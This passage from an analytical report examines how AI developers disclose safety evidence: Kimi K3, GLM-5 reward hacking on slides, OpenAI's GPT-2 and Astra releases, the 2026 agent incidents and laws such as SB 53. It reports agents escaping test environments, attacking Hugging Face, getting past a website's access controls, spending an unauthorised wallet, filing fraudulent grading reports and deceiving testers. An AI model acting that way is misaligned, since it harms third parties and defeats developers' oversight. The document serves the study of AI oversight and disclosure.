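The announcement gives no rate for these unexpected decisions. Its notes cover 19 capability benchmarks and no safety tests. The developers probably had plenty of evidence, since an early version of K3 did most of their work on optimizing low-level GPU code. They could have sampled those sessions and counted how often K3 did something nobody had asked for. The company later published a separate technical report with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so level three applies only to the announcement.

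Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is the only Chinese developer in the 2025 index that has published a safety framework. *GLM-5*, a technical report from February 2026, describes reward hacking by a model learning to make presentation slides. Software displayed each slide and rewarded the model if the elements had suitable sizes and positions. The model learned to meet these criteria by cutting off text that did not fit or by manipulating the spacing. The team then changed the display software to prevent this.

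That is level five for reward hacking, because the team changed its method. As with ROME, the account skips level four, because it gives examples of the tricks but not their frequency. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, but that figure measures slide quality after the whole training process.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's ability in computer security "developed faster than we expected" during training. On 869 tasks that involve exploiting security flaws, each limited to six hours, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 130 and GLM-5.2 at 39. This reaches level four for misuse by attackers, though the card presents the scores as an achievement.

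Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 online and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, after further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

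This is staged deployment, which Casper and colleagues had found in none of the reports they examined, and it puts GLM-5.3 at level five. However, the model card omits what the partners tested, what they found and what result would have stopped the release, so outsiders can see that Z.ai waited but can't learn much from it. The technical report listed for citation is *GLM-5*, which first appeared six months before GLM-5.3.

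A delay between launching a model and releasing its weights does not by itself show that a company was being careful. Moonshot AI also launched K3 online before releasing the weights, but it described the interval as time to settle technical details with partners.

| Document or decision | Hazard | Level | What readers still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 announcement | Unexpected decisions on the user's behalf | 3 | How often they happen |
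| *GLM-5* | Reward hacking on slides | 5 | How often it happened |
| *GLM-5.3* model card | Help for attackers | 4 | A conclusion about the risk |
| GLM-5.3's delayed weights | Help for attackers | 5 | The results of the evaluation |

According to the footnotes to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai restricted which websites the agent could reach in the security tests to prevent cheating, and in one of these tests it also removed the code's version history. In a coding test, it used fixed rules and a language model to catch unauthorised downloads. Z.ai must have thought that the agent might cheat or download files without authorisation, but the footnotes do not give the number of attempts.

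Outsiders have measured some of what these documents leave out. *LiveClawBench* (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in which they could leak private data, expose passwords or destroy files. GLM-5.1 scored 59.5 out of 100 and GLM-5.2 scored 58.6. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the best capability score but scored only 51.3 on these tasks. With 12 tasks, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The score also counts task completion, so it does not measure safety alone. The agents often resisted people who tried to manipulate them, but they copied malicious instructions and sensitive information into emails, reports and code.

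K3 received an independent audit in August, after its weights were released. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the developer's own service with the official weights running on third-party servers. The developer's service had a content filter and used K3's step-by-step reasoning, while the third-party setup had neither. Users may encounter either setup, but because the filter and the reasoning changed together, the comparison alone can't show how much the filter contributed.

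### STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests

Even when a company publishes results from a test of dangerous abilities, readers often can't tell what they mean. A low score may mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or only that it refused to answer. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to get round a refusal.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for these reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report that follows it should answer questions such as these:

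- What threat does the test relate to, and what score would indicate a worrying ability?
- How many questions were there, and who or what graded them?
- Which version of the model took the test, and which safeguards were active?
- How uncertain is the score, and how do people perform on the same questions?
- What does the company conclude about the risk, and what evidence would change its mind?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?

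The last question is unusual, and it is useful because results that a team received the evening before launch can hardly have influenced the decision. If some details might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could follow every item and still describe a poor test, but readers could then see that it was poor.

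The authors think the checklist would be easy to extend to computer security, and the GLM-5.3 card shows what an extension might add. Z.ai gives the number of tasks, the software that ran the agent, the time limits and many of the settings, so the card would do fairly well on explaining how the tests worked. It would do badly on explaining what the results mean, because it does not set a score that would be cause for concern, state which safeguards were active, give the uncertainty or draw a conclusion about risk.

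There is little evidence yet of how widely companies have adopted STREAM. Experts from AI companies advised on it, which shows some interest but doesn't commit the companies to using it. Neither the K3 announcement nor the GLM-5.3 card mentions it, though neither reports chemical or biological tests. The agent index covered compliance with several standards and laws, but STREAM was not among its examples. A researcher could measure uptake by applying the STREAM checklist to each company's system cards from before and after August 2025, then comparing any change with the change in reporting on items STREAM doesn't cover.

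### Selective disclosure or unpublished work

Staufer and colleagues suspect that companies choose what to publish in ways that flatter them. They call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes high-level principles but withholds much of the evidence needed to judge the risk. The K3 announcement fits this description because it gives scores for ability but only a warning about behaviour.

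The index supports this reading less strongly than it first appears to. Developers had published capability benchmarks for nine products and internal safety results for five, a difference of only four. For most of the 30 agents, the researchers found no test results of either kind. Many of the developers sell to businesses, which may care more about security certificates than benchmark scores, and these developers may regard all test results as private.

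Alternatively, companies may do more for safety than they publish. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their index may miss internal tests. IBM may be an example. The researchers found no documented way to stop an agent for four products, including IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate. But in the interviews described earlier, developers of IBM agent products said they had built approval steps and access controls, though possibly for products other than Orchestrate.

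If unpublished safety work explained most of the gap, though, more companies might have been expected to mention it when the researchers invited corrections. Companies made substantive comments on only four products. This is mild evidence, because companies can easily ignore an email from academics and could not have filled a gap with results they wanted to keep secret.

Some companies probably don't test their agents for safety, while others probably test them and don't publish the results. Outsiders can't tell which companies do which by counting published results. The difference matters less to a buyer than to a critic, because an unpublished test doesn't help a buyer choose between two agents. A company could keep its results private and still publish a list of the hazards it tested, the date of each test and the name of anyone outside the company who saw the results. The index could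 then distinguish untested agents from those whose results were secret.

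## Decisions to withhold, delay or release a system, and reports of incidents

A developer that keeps an agent off the market can lose sales and give competitors time to catch up. A decision to withhold or delay a system is therefore better evidence that the developer took a hazard seriously than a written warning is.

A decision to withhold or delay a system is imperfect evidence of safety concerns, because companies hold systems back for many reasons. For example, Z.ai and Moonshot AI both delayed releasing the weights of their latest models, but only Z.ai gave safety as its reason.

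### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the larger versions and the training data. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It also called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

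OpenAI then released the model in steps:

| Date | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

The delay gave OpenAI and its university partners time to measure the hazard. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text, and the largest version averaged 6.91 out of 10, barely above 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. GPT-2 therefore reached both level four (a measured hazard) and level five (a changed release) on the disclosure scale. Few of the systems discussed so far have reached both levels for the same hazard.

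Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Some called it a publicity stunt, since headlines about an AI too dangerous to release brought OpenAI more attention than an ordinary release would have. Others complained that they could not check the results or work on defences without the model. OpenAI's partnerships solved this problem only for the few groups it had chosen.

The delay also did not keep the technology scarce for long. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. When OpenAI released its largest version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take this as proof that the caution was unnecessary, while supporters could reply that the delay gave people time to prepare.

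Few developers followed OpenAI's example closely. The largest version of Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news, was at first available only to researchers who applied. Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, in full that September. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3 but sold access to the model. Withholding weights is weak evidence of concern about safety if it also protects a company's income.

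### The delays to Astra

OpenAI's delays in 2026 followed an attack by its own agents. In July it was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models with some safeguards reduced. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI says it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the runs held back longer included the largest one OpenAI had planned.

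OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that, as the launch approached in September, OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

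Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models, saying in mid-August that it did not need to pause the most capable ones as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, since it was OpenAI's agents that had just attacked someone. But the contrast shows that the length of a safety document is a poor guide to what a company will give up.

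### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

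The problem was apparently the model's behaviour. Reuters, also citing the Journal, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the New York Times as reporting that the model failed to meet the company's own safety standards. OpenAI put it more mildly in public, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

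Outsiders cannot learn from that phrase what standard OpenAI applied or how far the model fell short of it. A useful explanation would have given the number of test tasks, the share in which GPT-6.1 Astra deceived someone or exceeded its permissions, the same figures for the model already on sale, and the highest rate OpenAI would have accepted. Other developers could then have judged whether their own agents would meet the standard.

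OpenAI said more about its process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model can move to the next:

1. During research, OpenAI trains the model without live internet access, and teams of its models try to break out of the test environment. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.
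2. Before employees use the model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
3. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that these demands for evidence slow its releases, and that it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its standards. This makes the decision sound more like a delay than the cancellation reported in headlines. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the company went without an upgraded flagship for perhaps a month longer than planned. That hurts OpenAI in a competitive market, but much less than abandoning a product line would.

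OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rates the model "critical" for cybersecurity, so dangerous ability alone did not keep it off the market. This is consistent with reports that GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its conduct.

The same document also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Readers don't learn what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, how the company noticed or how long the work stopped, even though that model's cancellation received far more attention than this pause.

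On the day it confirmed that cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, and regulators of aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It admits it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft. Even a rough version would cover the training stage, which conference questions about societal impact rarely cover.

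### Incident reports in 2026

Publishing an incident report harms a company less than cancelling a release, but it can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI began publishing such reports regularly only after outsiders had exposed some of its incidents.

Hugging Face discovered the July attack and told OpenAI. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described another case, in which OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI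 Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

Eleven days later, OpenAI published reports of six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six reports were the first under its new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, the public list had grown to 19 incidents.

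Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, gives enough dates to work out some of the delays:

| What the agent did | When it happened | When OpenAI published it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission | June | Mid-October | More than three months |
| Spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not provided | 26 June | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
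| Tried to upload fraudulent reports while grading another model | 6 October | By 16 October | At most 10 days |

In the wallet case, OpenAI discovered the payment in September, between 67 and 96 days after it happened, and published the case within about six weeks. Most of the delay came before discovery, so a rule that companies must publish within 15 days of discovery would not have prevented it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic. The October case came out much faster, which is encouraging, but one case cannot show that the new monitoring is responsible.

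The reports are unusually informative about how the agents behaved. In the hospital case, the website blocked the agent's first request, and the agent found a way around the access controls. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct.

The grader's mistake may matter more than the download, because the same mistake in training would reward the agent for breaking in. Forlini reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects such rewards contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it has improved its grading.

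These reports reach level three, and the new monitoring and grading take them to level five. Like the ROME paper, they give no rates.

The list is also incomplete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) counts 28 incidents in the company's public log. If both figures are right and the company and the state count the same kinds of event, the public can read about at most 35% of them:

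28 / 80 = 0.35.

The two lists may not match. For example, a grader that files a fraudulent report has misbehaved but may not have escaped from anything.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations yet, but they show the weakness of a system in which the company chooses what to publish. OpenAI lets employees propose incidents for disclosure and sends disagreements to its own Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can dispute a decision to withhold an incident only if they learn of the incident some other way.

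Anthropic published its own report in October on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. Two companies reporting incidents within weeks of each other might be the start of a norm, though officials were already asking questions by then. Pennsylvania's attorney general had joined a coalition of states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

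Compared with these reports, ROME's developers disclosed their agent's cryptocurrency mining under less outside pressure, though in much less detail.

### What the law requires

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". The definitions in California's law, SB 53, largely support that view.

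SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law as passed recognises four kinds of incident:

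- access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

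An agent that spends a stranger's cryptocurrency does not physically injure anyone. The Hugging Face attack might come closest to falling under the rule on deception, but lawyers could dispute whether it showed a higher catastrophic risk. The first page of Bonta's complaint cites California's statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, but not SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people when it said it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. If the claim succeeds, vague reassurances could become a legal risk, and companies might check their statements more carefully or make fewer of them.

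The European Union's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. The code's safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement a year later |
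| What developers publish | A report with each new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to limit systemic risk |
| What they send to officials | Critical safety incidents; large developers also send regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Full frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

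Much of this information never reaches the public. The European code comes closer than SB 53 to covering the Hugging Face attack, because it mentions serious cybersecurity breaches and requires them to be reported within five days. But the EU AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is less clear whether it applies to an experimental model inside a company.

The thresholds exclude most of the systems whose papers appear in earlier sections. A common estimate of training computation is

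operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text on which a model trains. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. ROME has only about 3 billion active parameters, so it would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens to reach even the European threshold. European officials can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but its developers would otherwise have none of the safety chapter's duties. University teams are even further from the thresholds.

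The laws have clearly led the largest companies to publish some documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The company says that some of its internal practices go further than the law and do not depend on legal computing thresholds.

It is harder to tell whether the laws led developers to measure more hazards. A researcher could compare system cards from before and after January 2026, using developers just below California's threshold as the comparison group. The comparison should stop in June or treat later months separately, because the Hugging Face attack gave all developers a reason to say more about agents, including those the law didn't cover.

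### Results published without the model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Companies usually launch a system and publish its scores at the same time.

A reader can check a mathematical proof without using the model that found it, but the proof does not show what happened during the search. A correct proof would look the same if the model had tried to tamper with the software that checks its work, or had looked for help on a system it was not allowed to enter.

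SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report when it makes a frontier model available to others, and the European code links its model reports to when the model is placed on the market. Publishing a model's proofs neither makes the model available to others nor places it on the market. By contrast, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a safety overview covering the model's hacking abilities, its resistance to jailbreaks and the monitoring of its internal use.

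A company that shows what an unreleased model can do could attach a page on how the model ran, covering what tools and internet access it had, how many of its attempts someone inspected, and whether any of them broke a rule. It would be excessive to demand this for every theorem. Keeping the model private protects the public from misuse by customers, but the Hugging Face agents also ran on models that no customer could use.

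### Whether describing a failure helps attackers

Companies sometimes have a good reason to say less about an incident. An account of how an agent got past a website's access controls could help a person do the same, particularly if the site's owner has not yet fixed the flaw. Details about monitoring are also risky, because a later model might be trained on them and learn what the monitors miss.

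Keeping incidents secret can also harm people. Many companies train agents with automated graders, test environments and reinforcement learning, so they are likely to run into the same failures. A team that reads about the grader in the hospital case can check right away whether its own grader rewards break-ins. Otherwise, it may learn of the problem only after its agent has damaged someone's website.

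Computer-security researchers have long compromised by telling the owner of faulty software first, allowing time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that this would work equally well for AI research. A software company can often repair a flaw soon after learning of it, but no patch can protect society from convincing fake text.

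That distinction helps separate GPT-2 from the incidents of 2026. OpenAI worried that other people would misuse GPT-2, and no announcement could prevent that. An agent's escape from a test environment is much more like a software flaw, because the developer controls the environment and can fix it. After the fix, a general description of the escape is very useful to other developers and of little use to attackers.

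OpenAI's report on the hospital data follows roughly this approach. It describes the agent's conduct and the grader's failure but does not name the government website. Leaving out the name is reasonable while the site might still be vulnerable, as long as OpenAI has told the site's owner. If the owner does not know, leaving out the name mainly protects OpenAI. Bonta's complaint does not name the affected public agencies either, and Focal News points out that this leaves many institutions unsure whether they were affected.

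The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason for withholding rates. Nobody can break into a website by learning that an agent exceeded its permissions in 12 of 10,000 attempts. The same applies to the dates of an incident and its discovery, the number of attempts inspected and the result that would have stopped a release. If a figure is dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body instead of publishing it, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest.
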